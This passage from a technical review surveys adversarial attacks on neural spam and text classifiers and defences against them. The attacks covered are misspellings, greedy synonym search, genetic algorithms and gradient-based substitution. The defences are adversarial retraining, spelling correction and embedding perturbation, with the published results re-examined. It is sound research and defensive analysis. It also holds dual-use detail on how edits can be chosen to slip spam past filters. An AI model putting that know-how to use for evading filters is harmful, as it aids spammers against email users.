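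| Feed-forward network | 98.40% | 81.08% | 79.36% | 96.83% |
| Transformer | 97.17% | 85.60% | 85.41% | 96.57% |
| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 55.38% | 63.67% | 93.82% |

This comparison is biased against the LSTM, which looks like one of the weakest designs here. The spam weights came from an LSTM, so the attack suited that filter and had to transfer to the other five. Hotoğlu and colleagues give this as the reason for the LSTM's large drop. When they chose words by attention weights instead, the unknown-token attack left the LSTM at 86.67% and the feed-forward network lowest, at 84.22%. DistilBERT's drop is harder to explain, since it was as large as the LSTM's even though the attack used another model's scores.

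The fixed word list also reduced the recurrent network's accuracy by a surprising amount. The same attack using replace-one scores, which take each word's context into account, only reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 82.47%. The budget may partly explain the difference. It is a share of the corpus rather than a limit on each message, so a message with many listed words could lose most of its content. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy editing may be impractical, and that it is hard to verify whether the edited message is still spam.

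Their tables also show that, for the five filters other than DistilBERT, inserting characters into the chosen words and deleting those words gave accuracies less than one percentage point apart, however the words were ranked. These filters probably dropped misspelled words from the message instead of replacing them with the unknown token. If so, this preprocessing choice affects robustness. With spam weights, the LSTM scored 65.35% when the chosen words were deleted and 55.38% when the unknown token replaced them.

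Replacing words with synonyms barely affected any filter, but this was a weak test. Many of the selected words had no synonym, so the attack changed little of the text, and it did not search for the most damaging replacement.

When the attack added a whole ham sentence to each spam message, the LSTM still scored 98.43%, but it scored only 86.40% when the attack added a spam sentence to each ham message. Results on the other two corpora were broadly similar, although the attack did less harm on TREC 2007, a much larger corpus in which it changed only 0.3% of the words.

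For the last test, Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old language model, write 500 spam and 500 ham emails. The LSTM classified 45.6% of them correctly, DistilBERT 71.0%, and the other four classifiers between 32.2% and 39.8%. Because these emails were new, not edited versions of messages the filters had recognised, the test measures how well filters trained on the Enron corpus classify unfamiliar writing. It is weaker evidence about whether an attacker can evade the filters by editing a message they recognise.

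### Searching for damaging synonyms

A more thorough search makes synonym attacks far more effective. Kuleshov and colleagues attacked an LSTM filter with a 512-dimensional state, trained on TREC 2007. Their attack tries replacing each word in a message with each of its 15 nearest words in a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. It keeps the single replacement that most raises the score of the wrong class, then repeats the search on the edited message. It stops when that score reaches 0.7 or it has replaced half the words.

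This is a greedy search, since it always takes the best next step and never goes back. It needs many queries because a 190-word message has up to 2,850 possible replacements at each step, while DeepWordBug needs about 190 queries in total.

The search cut the LSTM's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8%. When Kuleshov and colleagues chose replacements at random from the same candidates, accuracy was still 98.6%, so ordinary variation in wording barely affected the filter, and the search caused the drop. The same search cut accuracy to 15.1% for naive Bayes and 64.5% for a word-level CNN.

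Five people labelled each message in a sample of the emails. On average they were right about 87% of the originals and 93% of the edited versions, so the attack hadn't made the messages harder for people to classify. The edits sometimes weakened the sales pitch, though. In one loan offer, "dear homeowner" became "pricey landowner" and "http" became "myspace", which would break the link. Kuleshov and colleagues normally required the edited text to be about as fluent as the original, but they dropped this rule for spam because many messages were already garbled.

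*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reached a lower accuracy with fewer word changes. Its attack first paraphrases up to 60% of the sentences in an email with a model, keeping the versions that most raise the score for the wrong class. It then replaces up to 20% of the words. To do this, it uses gradients to find the five most influential words, then queries the filter to compare combinations of replacements, so the method isn't purely black-box.

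An LSTM's accuracy on TREC 2007 fell from 99.7% to 31.1%. Lei and colleagues also ran the earlier greedy search on their own LSTM, using their own candidate words and changing at most 50% of the words. That search reduced accuracy to 37.6%. In the human check, the majority vote of five people was correct for 80% of the attacked emails. The check used only 60 texts across spam, news and reviews, and half of them were unaltered.

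A separate test compared ways of searching for word replacements against a word-level CNN filter, without paraphrasing sentences. When up to 20% of an email's words could be changed, gradients alone fooled the filter on 3.4% of emails, the greedy search on 24.9%, and the mixture of gradients and queries on 45.3%. The mixture also took about a quarter of the greedy search's time. Gradients seem more useful for finding where to edit than for choosing the new word. However, the filter randomly switched off 5% of its units at each query, and this noise made it harder for the greedy search to detect the small gain from a single replacement.

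### Why a greedy search might be good enough

Finding the best set of edits is a hard problem. Lei and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They then ask when a greedy search comes close to the best answer. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by editing only the words at the positions in S. The function f is submodular if edits have diminishing returns, that is, if

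f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

whenever Y contains every position in X and i is in neither set. In plain terms, permission to edit one more word helps an attacker who can edit few words at least as much as one who can already edit many. A classical theorem guarantees that a greedy search on such a function achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for the same number of edits.

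Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for a recurrent network if the state is a single number, the recurrent and output weights are positive, and the activation function never decreases and is concave (its slope never increases). In such a network, another push to the state adds less when earlier edits have already pushed it further.

These conditions are very restrictive. Their LSTM doesn't meet them, because it had gates and 512 numbers in its state. Even the toy filter, with its single-number state and positive weights, doesn't meet them, because tanh is concave only for positive inputs. Misspelling "claim" alone lowers the toy filter's final state by 0.04, but misspelling it after "free" lowers the state by 0.07, so the first edit makes the second more effective. Two other common activation functions, the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, aren't concave over all inputs either.

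The theorem therefore gives an intuition for why greedy attacks work, but no guarantee for the filters that researchers attacked. A filter that survives a greedy search may still fail on a combination of edits that the search missed, so accuracy under such an attack is best read as an upper limit on accuracy under the worst edits allowed.

### Which way the errors run

These experiments edited both spam and ham and mostly reported overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also falls when the filter blocks edited ham, which doesn't help a spammer.

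Gao and colleagues found a reason to expect many errors of that kind. In the Enron corpus, 70% of unknown tokens occur in spam, although spam makes up only 51% of the messages. Spammers were already misspelling words to evade filters. One of the paper's examples, a refinancing offer, contained "ref inance" before the attack, and "inance" was not in the filter's vocabulary. A network trained on such mail can learn to treat unknown words as a sign of spam.

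Misspelling a suspicious word then removes one sign of spam and adds another. If the toy filter had learned an embedding of 0.9 for the unknown token, "frree" would have left the spam probability at 0.79. Misspellings in ham would be more harmful, because they would replace innocent words with a suspicious token. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason their attack is better at turning ham into spam than the reverse. The attack can still work on spam, as in the refinancing offer, where misspelling "news" and "thousands" lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

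Hotoğlu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because the labels in their tables appear to be mixed up. These are the printed counts for the LSTM on Enron.

| Printed label | No attack | Unknown-token attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 3,208 | 241 |
| False positives | 39 | 3,006 |
| True negatives | 3,439 | 3,494 |
| False negatives | 58 | 3 |

If "positive" means spam, true positives plus false negatives equal all the spam in the test set. An attack can't change that total, but here it drops from 3,266 to 244. True positives plus false positives stay at 3,247, and true negatives plus false negatives stay at 3,497. Those must be the sizes of the two classes, so some of the counts have swapped labels.

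If the 3,497 messages are spam, the labels for true positives and true negatives are swapped, and the attack made the filter block 3,006 of 3,247 ham messages and miss only three spam messages. If the 3,247 messages are spam, the labels for false positives and false negatives are swapped, and 3,006 of the spam messages (93%) got through.

The class sizes suggest that the 3,497 messages are spam. Enron contains slightly more spam than ham, and a random fifth of it should contain about 3,435 spam messages, with a standard deviation of about 37. A count of 3,497 is within two standard deviations of that, while 3,247 is five below. The reported recall under attack, 99.91%, also matches 3,494 divided by 3,497.

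Some evidence points the other way. Hotoğlu and colleagues write that the attack caused the filters to mislabel spam as ham. When they added a spam sentence to each ham message, the LSTM's errors among the 3,497 rose from 58 to 903, which makes more sense if those messages are ham. On balance, the extra errors in the unknown-token attack seem more likely to have been blocked ham, but this is an inference from the tables.

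Some of the other accuracy figures are so low that blocked ham can't account for all the errors. If a share s of the test messages is spam and accuracy under attack is a, spam recall can be no higher than a/s, so at least 1 − a/s of the spam must have got through. The table applies this bound to the attacks on recurrent filters, assuming that each test set had the same share of spam as its corpus. For the unknown-token attack, it gives the two values implied by the printed counts.

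| Attack | Corpus (share of spam) | Accuracy under attack | Spam that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, temporal tail score (Gao and colleagues) | Enron (51%) | 25.8% | 49% to 100% |
| Synonyms (Kuleshov and colleagues) | TREC 2007 (67%) | 39.8% | 40% to 90% |
| Paraphrases and synonyms (Lei and colleagues) | TREC 2007 (67%) | 31.1% | 53% to 100% |
| Unknown token (Hotoğlu and colleagues) | Enron (51%) | 55.38% | 0.1% or 93% |

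The first three attacks would have been useful to a spammer, although the ranges are too wide to say which was best. For the unknown-token attack, a loss of 43 points of accuracy could mean that nearly all the spam reached the inbox or that almost none did. The published examples also include changes in both directions. All the spam emails that Kuleshov and colleagues print moved towards ham, though one still had a spam score of 68% after the attack. In the main email example from Lei and colleagues, the attack changed the classification of a mailing-list discussion of the programming language R from ham to spam.

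## Retraining on a stored set of attacked messages

The simplest form of adversarial retraining, common in spam studies, has five steps.

1. Train a filter on ordinary messages.
2. Attack it on part of its training data and keep the edited copies.
3. Add the copies to the training data with their correct labels, so that an edited spam message goes in as spam.
4. Train again, either from scratch or from the weights the filter already has.
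5. Attack some test messages and compare the accuracy before and after.

The procedure searches for damaging edits only once, in step 2, against the filter that step 4 replaces. Step 5 can test the new filter with either a stored attack made against the old filter or a fresh attack made against the new one.

### How the two tests can disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter gives points to suspicious words and blocks any message that scores more than 3. "Free" is worth 3 points, "prize" is worth 2, "claim" and "winner" are worth 1 each, and the unknown token is worth 0. "Claim free prize winner" scores 7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer may misspell two of the four words.

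The best choice is "free" and "prize", which leaves a score of 2. Suppose most of the attacked training messages also have two misspelled words side by side. A recurrent network carries its state from one word to the next, so it can learn that two unknown tokens in a row indicate spam. Say retraining makes this pattern worth 3 points and changes nothing else.

| Misspelled words | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
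|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 2 (passes) | 5 (blocked) |
| claim, free | 3 (passes) | 6 (blocked) |
| free, winner | 3 (passes) | 3 (passes) |
| claim, prize | 4 (blocked) | 4 (blocked) |
| prize, winner | 4 (blocked) | 7 (blocked) |
| claim, winner | 5 (blocked) | 5 (blocked) |

The retrained filter blocks the stored message, but a new search finds "free" and "winner", which aren't neighbours. Retraining closed two of the three gaps, but the spammer can still use the third. The results on a test set of 1,000 spam messages might look like this.

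| Filter | Test | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered messages | 950 |
| Original | Attacked messages | 200 |
| Retrained | Unaltered messages | 940 |
| Retrained | Stored attack | 900 |
| Retrained | Fresh attack | 350 |

Retraining raises spam recall by 70 points on the stored attack and by 15 points on the fresh attack. The stored figure is useful because old spam campaigns keep circulating, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a spammer who adapts.

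Accuracy on a stored set of attacked messages can also rise for reasons unrelated to retraining. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, replaced words in Yelp reviews with synonyms until an LSTM classified only 33% correctly. A word-level CNN with ordinary training classified 85% of the same edited reviews correctly. Replacing the LSTM with the CNN would therefore have raised accuracy on the stored reviews by 52 points. But when the attack targeted the CNN itself, its accuracy fell to 34%.

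The effect would probably be smaller between two LSTMs trained from different random starting weights, because they would resemble each other more than an LSTM resembles a CNN. Still, a study that retrains from scratch and tests on stored attacks needs a second network with ordinary training for comparison.

### Retraining on misspellings

Gao and colleagues retrained a classifier on text altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the words a classifier relies on most. They attacked 20,000 training texts, added the results to the originals, and trained for 10 full passes (epochs) through the combined set. Accuracy on attacked text rose from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

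The paper doesn't name the dataset used in the retraining experiment, but it was probably AG's News rather than Enron. An LSTM that sorted AG's News articles into four topics scored 12.28% when DeepWordBug substituted one letter per word, which matches the experiment's starting point. Gao and colleagues' lowest reported score for Enron is 25.8%. Their Enron training set also has only 26,972 messages, so the 20,000 they call a subset would be about three-quarters of it. Judging from these numbers, the 50-point gain was probably not measured on spam.

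Gao and colleagues also don't say whether they ran new attacks on the retrained network. They plot accuracy on attacked samples after each epoch, which suggests they used a fixed set of stored examples.

If the task was news, the distinction between stored and fresh attacks may matter less than usual. AG's News articles average 40 words, and the attack could normally substitute up to 30 letters, enough to misspell three-quarters of the words in an average article. Any two choices of 30 words out of 40 share at least 20, so a fresh attack would look much like the stored one. Enron messages average 190 words, so a fresh attack could misspell 30 different words. A gain on short news articles is therefore weak evidence for a similar gain on email.

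### Retraining on synonyms

Lei and colleagues report a clearer result for spam, using an attack that paraphrases sentences and then replaces words. They attacked a random 20% of the training data, added the results to the training set with correct labels, and retrained. They did this for TREC 2007, where 20% is between 12,000 and 14,000 emails, and also for fake-news detection and Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy under attack.

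| Task | LSTM before | LSTM after | Word-level CNN before | Word-level CNN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (TREC 2007) | 31.1% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| Fake news | 16.5% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Reviews (Yelp) | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.1% | 44.4% |

Retraining slightly lowered the spam LSTM's clean accuracy, from 99.7% to 99.5%, and raised that of the other five classifiers by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

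Retraining raised the spam LSTM's accuracy under attack by 19 points to 50.1%, but a filter that blocked every message would score 67%, because two-thirds of TREC 2007 is spam. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much spam got through. If the test set had the same mix as the corpus, between 25% and 75% of the attacked spam passed the retrained filter, compared with 53% to 100% before. Because those ranges overlap, the whole gain could in principle have come from the filter blocking less ham. Lei and colleagues don't say whether they ran the attack again on the retrained networks.

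Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) report no gain from retraining in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their target was an LSTM with 128 units that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts over several generations.

The attack starts with 60 copies of the review, each with one word replaced by a near-synonym. To choose each replacement, it takes the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together and drops any that are too distant. It keeps the four that a language model ranks as most likely in context, then picks whichever of them most raises the score for the wrong label.

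If no copy fools the classifier, the attack keeps the best one and breeds 59 more. It picks two parents for each new copy at random, favouring those with high scores. The copy takes each word from one parent or the other, and then the attack makes one more replacement. The attack can run for up to 20 generations and change up to 20% of the words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. With the replacement step alone, it succeeded on 52%. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the edited reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

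Alzantot and colleagues then attacked 1,000 training reviews, added the altered reviews to the training set and trained a new LSTM from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. They call the experiment preliminary and give no figure for robustness on the test set. They say they wanted to see whether retraining lowered the attack's success rate, so they presumably ran the attack again on the new network.

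### Why the results differ

| Study | Text | Attacked share of retraining data | What the test used | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Probably news | Half | Not stated, probably stored attacks | About 12% to 62% |
| Lei and colleagues | Spam | At most a sixth | Not stated | 31.1% to 50.1% |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Film reviews | 4% | The added reviews themselves | Near 100% after retraining |
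| Alzantot and colleagues | Film reviews | 4% | Test reviews, probably a fresh attack | No gain |

The last two rows describe the same network. If Alzantot and colleagues had reported only the first of these rows, their study would look like the most successful of the three. Much of the disagreement between the studies could therefore come from differences in how they tested their networks. But Gao and colleagues and Lei and colleagues saw gains on test texts that were not in the retraining data, so retraining helped with more than the examples it used.

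The number of attacked examples is another likely reason. The genetic attack averaged 43.5 seconds per success on a graphics processor, so 1,000 reviews would take about 12 hours and 20,000 about ten days. DeepWordBug needs only about one query per word.

The kind of edit probably matters too, because a network can learn to handle missing words in general but has to learn synonyms more or less one at a time. A word-level network treats a misspelled word as missing, and there are about 850 million ways to remove 30 words from a 40-word article. Replacing words with synonyms allows far more variants. Alzantot and colleagues cut reviews to 100 words, and if every word in such a review had four usable synonyms, there would be more than 10²⁶ ways to change 15 of them.

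*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, by Kuleshov and colleagues, offers an explanation for the weakness to synonyms that also suggests why retraining helps only partly. In a large vocabulary, many rare words occur more often in one class purely by chance. Suppose that spam and ham are equally common, and that 10,000 words unrelated to either class each occur in five training messages. About 300 of those words will appear only in ham. A classifier may treat them as signs of legitimate mail, and an attacker can use any that are synonyms of a word in the message. In one of the paper's spam examples, the attack changed "area" to "realm". Adding that message to the training data as spam teaches the filter about "realm" but leaves hundreds of other accidental signs in place.

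That 2018 study, which attacked an LSTM spam filter, suggested adversarial training on word replacements as a defence. The 2021 follow-up ran its retraining experiment on DNA instead of email. The LSTM had to tell real coding sequences of mouse DNA from partly scrambled ones, and the attack could only swap a three-letter group for another that encodes the same amino acid. Kuleshov and colleagues trained the LSTM with small perturbations of its embeddings, then generated new attacks against it. Accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

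This is a gain of 25 points on a fresh attack, but it came from a different kind of training that used no stored examples. DNA also has only four letters, so a classifier has no long list of rare words to misjudge. An email filter would probably be harder to protect this way.

### Retraining a spam filter in several sessions

elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, proposed a way to keep retraining a filter that is already in use. A second model, the detector, looks for attacked messages in the filter's traffic, and the filter trains on what the detector finds. The detector works from the values in the filter's last layers before the output, where a small edit often makes a large difference. Because detection happens separately from filtering, it doesn't delay incoming mail.

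The filter was a hybrid BiLSTM with 100-dimensional GloVe word vectors. It correctly labelled 98.07% of unaltered test messages from Enron. elShehaby and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler, a black-box method that replaces words with similar ones, and generated 505 attacked messages. They retrained the filter in three sessions on batches that mixed attacked and unaltered messages.

Repeated training on new data can make a network forget what it learned before. One of the two methods they tried, elastic weight consolidation, discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss. In its usual form, the network minimises

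L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new messages, θ_i* is the old value of weight i, and F_i (the Fisher information) estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered for earlier messages can therefore move only a little. The other method, plain fine-tuning, continues training without a penalty.

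| | Before | After session 1 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 69.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.7% | 94.5% | 96.4% |

These are averages over five runs. The paper's headline claim, a rise from 69% to over 88%, is for the method with the penalty, although fine-tuning without it did better on the attacked test set. After the third session, the reported standard deviations imply 95% intervals of roughly 86.5% to 89.5% with the penalty and 94.8% to 97.9% without it. These intervals don't overlap, but elShehaby and colleagues call the difference insignificant on the grounds that the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original training messages from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%, while the penalty prevented any loss.

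The paper reports three sessions but describes no new attack on the retrained filter. All the attacked messages seem to come from one run of TextFooler against the original filter, which would make this a stored attack that did not adapt between sessions. The starting accuracy of 69.7% is high for a set of successful attacks, so the test set probably included unaltered messages or failed attacks. The gain on messages that had fooled the original filter is therefore unknown.

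In use, the method would depend heavily on the detector, which caught every attacked message in its test but also flagged 7% of the unaltered ones. Half of the test messages were attacked. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the detector would flag about 790 messages, and seven in eight of those would be unaltered. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because elShehaby and colleagues describe duplicating messages to balance the data before they describe splitting it, so copies of training messages could have ended up in the test set. The detector also only finds signs of tampering, so someone still has to decide whether a flagged message is spam before the filter can learn from it.

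### Correcting the spelling instead

An alternative for misspellings is to correct the text before classifying it, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Gao and colleagues did this by putting a spelling corrector in front of their AG's News LSTM. The table gives their full results by type of edit. On unaltered articles, the LSTM scored 88.45%.

| Change to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With autocorrect |
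|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One letter substituted | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

If the retraining experiment used the same LSTM and single-letter substitutions, correction beat retraining, about 75% to 62%. The comparison is biased toward correction because Gao and colleagues reused misspellings made against the LSTM alone. An attacker who knew about the corrector could choose misspellings that it repairs wrongly. Gao and colleagues also point out that correction is slow and removes the evidence of deliberate misspelling. Losing that evidence is a serious problem for a spam filter, which may have learned to treat a garbled word as a warning sign.

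Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a corrector for adversarial text and tested it under stronger attacks. The corrector is itself a BiLSTM. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, then predicts the intended word from the whole sentence. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. They trained the model on film reviews with misspelled words to correct other kinds of edits.

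The targeted classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap, delete, insert or replace inner letters in words of four or more letters. For one-letter attacks, the search tried every permitted edit in the sentence until one changed the label. For two-letter attacks, it kept the most damaging first edit and then tried every possible second edit. Pruthi and colleagues tested an open-source spelling corrector, After the Deadline, and two kinds of retraining, but they report the retraining results only for BERT, the transformer, and not for the BiLSTMs.

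| Classifier | Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, words | None | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| BiLSTM, words | After the Deadline | 79.3% | 55.8% | 37.0% |
| BiLSTM, words | Word recognition | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| BiLSTM, characters | None | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BiLSTM, characters | After the Deadline | 71.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| BiLSTM, characters | Word recognition | 70.7% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
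| BERT | None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT | Retraining, random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| BERT | Retraining, successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| BERT | After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| BERT | Word recognition | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Retraining helped very little. Adding an equal number of randomly misspelled reviews reduced BERT's accuracy under attack. The second kind of retraining used examples that had fooled the current network and, unlike the one-off procedure, generated new ones after each round. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points against one edit but lowered it by 4.4 points against two. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained networks had a low training error but failed when the attack changed words it hadn't changed in training. Alzantot and colleagues had found much the same with synonyms.

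Recognition also helped the BiLSTMs, though the word-level one gained only 4.6 points against a single edit. It was already the hardest network to attack, because most edits to a word can only turn it into the unknown token. A character-level network receives a different input for every misspelling, which gives the attacker more chances. The ordinary spelling corrector made the word-level BiLSTM slightly easier to fool.

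A corrector can do this if it gives the attacker more outputs to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues measure the effect by sensitivity, the number of different inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried. In an invented example, one corrector turns ten misspellings of "prize" into "prize" eight times, "price" once and "pride" once. Its error rate is 20% and its sensitivity is 3/10. Another returns "prize" seven times and the neutral word "a" three times, for an error rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 2/10. The second makes more mistakes, but the attacker can produce only one wrong input, which is harmless.

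The experiments showed the same trade-off. The version in the table replaces words it can't recognise with "a", and it got 10.6% of words wrong. A second version passed those words to another recogniser trained on a larger set of reviews, and it got 6.9% wrong. But under one-letter attacks, BERT scored 73.0% with the second version and 75.0% with the first.

On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral word cut BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names. Email is full of names, product codes and addresses, so a spam filter might lose accuracy in the same way. Spammers also don't have to leave a word's first and last letters unchanged. Nor did the attacks on the recogniser include splitting a word with a space, as in "ref inance" from the Enron corpus.

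## Retraining that searches for new attacks as it goes

In the points example above, one-off retraining blocked the stored message, but the spammer got through by misspelling "free" and "winner" instead. A second round of attack and training would add this new version to the training data. If the filter then raised "prize" from 2 points to 3, the new version would score 4, and none of the six ways to misspell two of the original message's words would get it through. The change would also make the filter more likely to block legitimate messages that mention a prize.

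Some training methods repeat this cycle throughout training, because the most damaging edit changes as the network learns. They may search for new attacks at every update or once per epoch. Some perturb the embeddings, which takes a single gradient computation, while others look for real words that fool the network, which takes longer.

### Perturbing the embeddings

The cheapest version comes from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The perturbation is

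r = ε g/‖g‖₂

Dividing by the length of g means that r always has length ε, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The network trains on both s and s + r, with the correct label for each, and computes a new r at every update. (The paper has a minus sign in this formula because its g is the gradient of the log-probability, which is the negative of the loss.)

For "claim free prize" and ε = 0.5, the toy filter's embeddings change from 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.16, 0.91 and 0.31, and the spam probability falls from 0.79 to 0.60. Most of the change is to "prize", because the last word has the most direct effect on the final state. No word in the toy vocabulary has an embedding of 0.31, so a spammer couldn't send this message.

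A network could make the perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

The main classifier was an LSTM with 1,024 units, trained on IMDB film reviews. It first learned to predict the next word, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The experiments also tested virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's output and penalises that change. This needs no labels, so the classifier could keep learning from the unlabelled reviews.

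| Perturbation during training | Error on unaltered test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 7.39% |
| Random, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

Random perturbations helped less because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it hardly changes the loss.

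All these figures are for unaltered reviews. Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on such text and said they did not intend the method as a defence, since a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer.

Later tests with real edits support this. Dong, Ji and colleagues (*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, 2021) trained a BiLSTM on IMDB with a version of the method that limits the perturbation of each word separately. They tried several limits and kept the most robust result. They then attacked the network with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm and with PWWS, a greedy attack that chooses synonyms by their effect on the classifier's confidence and by the importance of the word they replace. Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 20.1% under the genetic attack and from 0.2% to 11.7% under PWWS. Clean accuracy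 fell from 88.5% to 84.6%, probably because they chose the settings for robustness. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similarly limited benefit against character edits, where perturbing character embeddings cut HotFlip's success rate only from 98% to 87%.

Dong and colleagues explain the weakness geometrically. The perturbed embeddings fill a ball around the original word, but the word's synonyms don't lie evenly around it. A small ball leaves some of them out, and a ball large enough to hold them all also contains many points far from any synonym.

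### Choosing real synonyms with one gradient

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that made it practical to train on actual word substitutions.

1. List the synonyms of every word in the original text. A synonym is any word whose embedding lies within a distance of 0.5, after an adjustment called counter-fitting has moved words with opposite meanings apart.
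2. Run the network forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding.
3. For each synonym, subtract the old word's embedding from the new one and take the dot product of the result with the gradient. This estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. Keep the best synonym for each word.
4. Make only the swap with the highest estimate in the whole text.
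5. Stop if the label is now wrong and the attack has changed less than 25% of the words. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The dot product in step 3 is the "projection" in the method's name. It equals the length of the gradient multiplied by how far the swap moves the embedding in the gradient's direction. Papernot and colleagues' earlier attack matched only the signs of the gradient and the embedding change, and ignored how far the embedding moved.

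Suppose the toy filter's synonym list includes "collect" (−0.3) for "claim", "gratis" (−0.2) for "free", and "reward" (0.6) or "award" (0.5) for "prize", with invented embeddings in parentheses.

| Swap | Change in embedding | Estimated rise in loss, round 1 | Estimated rise in loss, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim → collect | −0.5 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| free → gratis | −1.2 | 0.055 | 0.124 |
| prize → reward | −0.2 | 0.051 | |
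| prize → award | −0.3 | 0.076 | |

The attack first picks "award", which lowers the spam probability from 0.79 to 0.70. It then computes new gradients and picks "gratis", which lowers the probability to 0.42, so the message gets through. (A real message would have to be longer, because two swaps in three words exceed the 25% limit.) "Gratis" would have been a better first choice, lowering the probability to 0.63 on its own, but the gradient underestimated the effect of such a large change. The method makes errors like this, but it is faster than a greedy search because it needs only one gradient per round, while a greedy search has to query the network about every synonym.

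During training, the attack runs against the current network to produce an altered copy x' of each text x. The network then minimises a paired loss:

α L(x) + (1 − α) L(x') + λ ‖F(x) − F(x')‖

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the original text and its altered copy. F stands for the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities, so the third term penalises any difference between these scores for the two texts. Wang and colleagues set α and λ to 0.5. For the toy message, the three terms come to 0.12, 0.43 and 0.82, so the third makes up more than half of the loss.

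### Results for LSTMs and BiLSTMs

Wang and colleagues tested a three-layer LSTM with 128 units per layer and a single-layer BiLSTM with 128 units in each direction. The texts were AG's News articles, Yahoo! Answers questions on ten topics and Wikipedia-based entries in 14 categories. None were spam. They ran five attacks anew against each network, using 200 test texts per dataset. The clean accuracies below are for the full test sets.

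| Texts | Attack | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, retrained | BiLSTM, ordinary | BiLSTM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | None | 92.6% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| AG's News | Gradient signs, synonyms only | 61.5% | 90.0% | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| AG's News | Greedy search | 35.0% | 88.0% | 40.0% | 87.5% |
| AG's News | PWWS | 30.0% | 88.0% | 29.0% | 87.5% |
| AG's News | Improved genetic | 26.5% | 88.0% | 25.5% | 87.5% |
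| AG's News | Fast gradient projection | 31.0% | 88.0% | 32.0% | 87.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | None | 75.1% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Gradient signs, synonyms only | 43.0% | 71.0% | 36.5% | 70.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Greedy search | 19.5% | 69.5% | 19.0% | 64.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | PWWS | 12.5% | 68.5% | 11.0% | 65.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Improved genetic | 5.5% | 67.5% | 7.0% | 64.0% |
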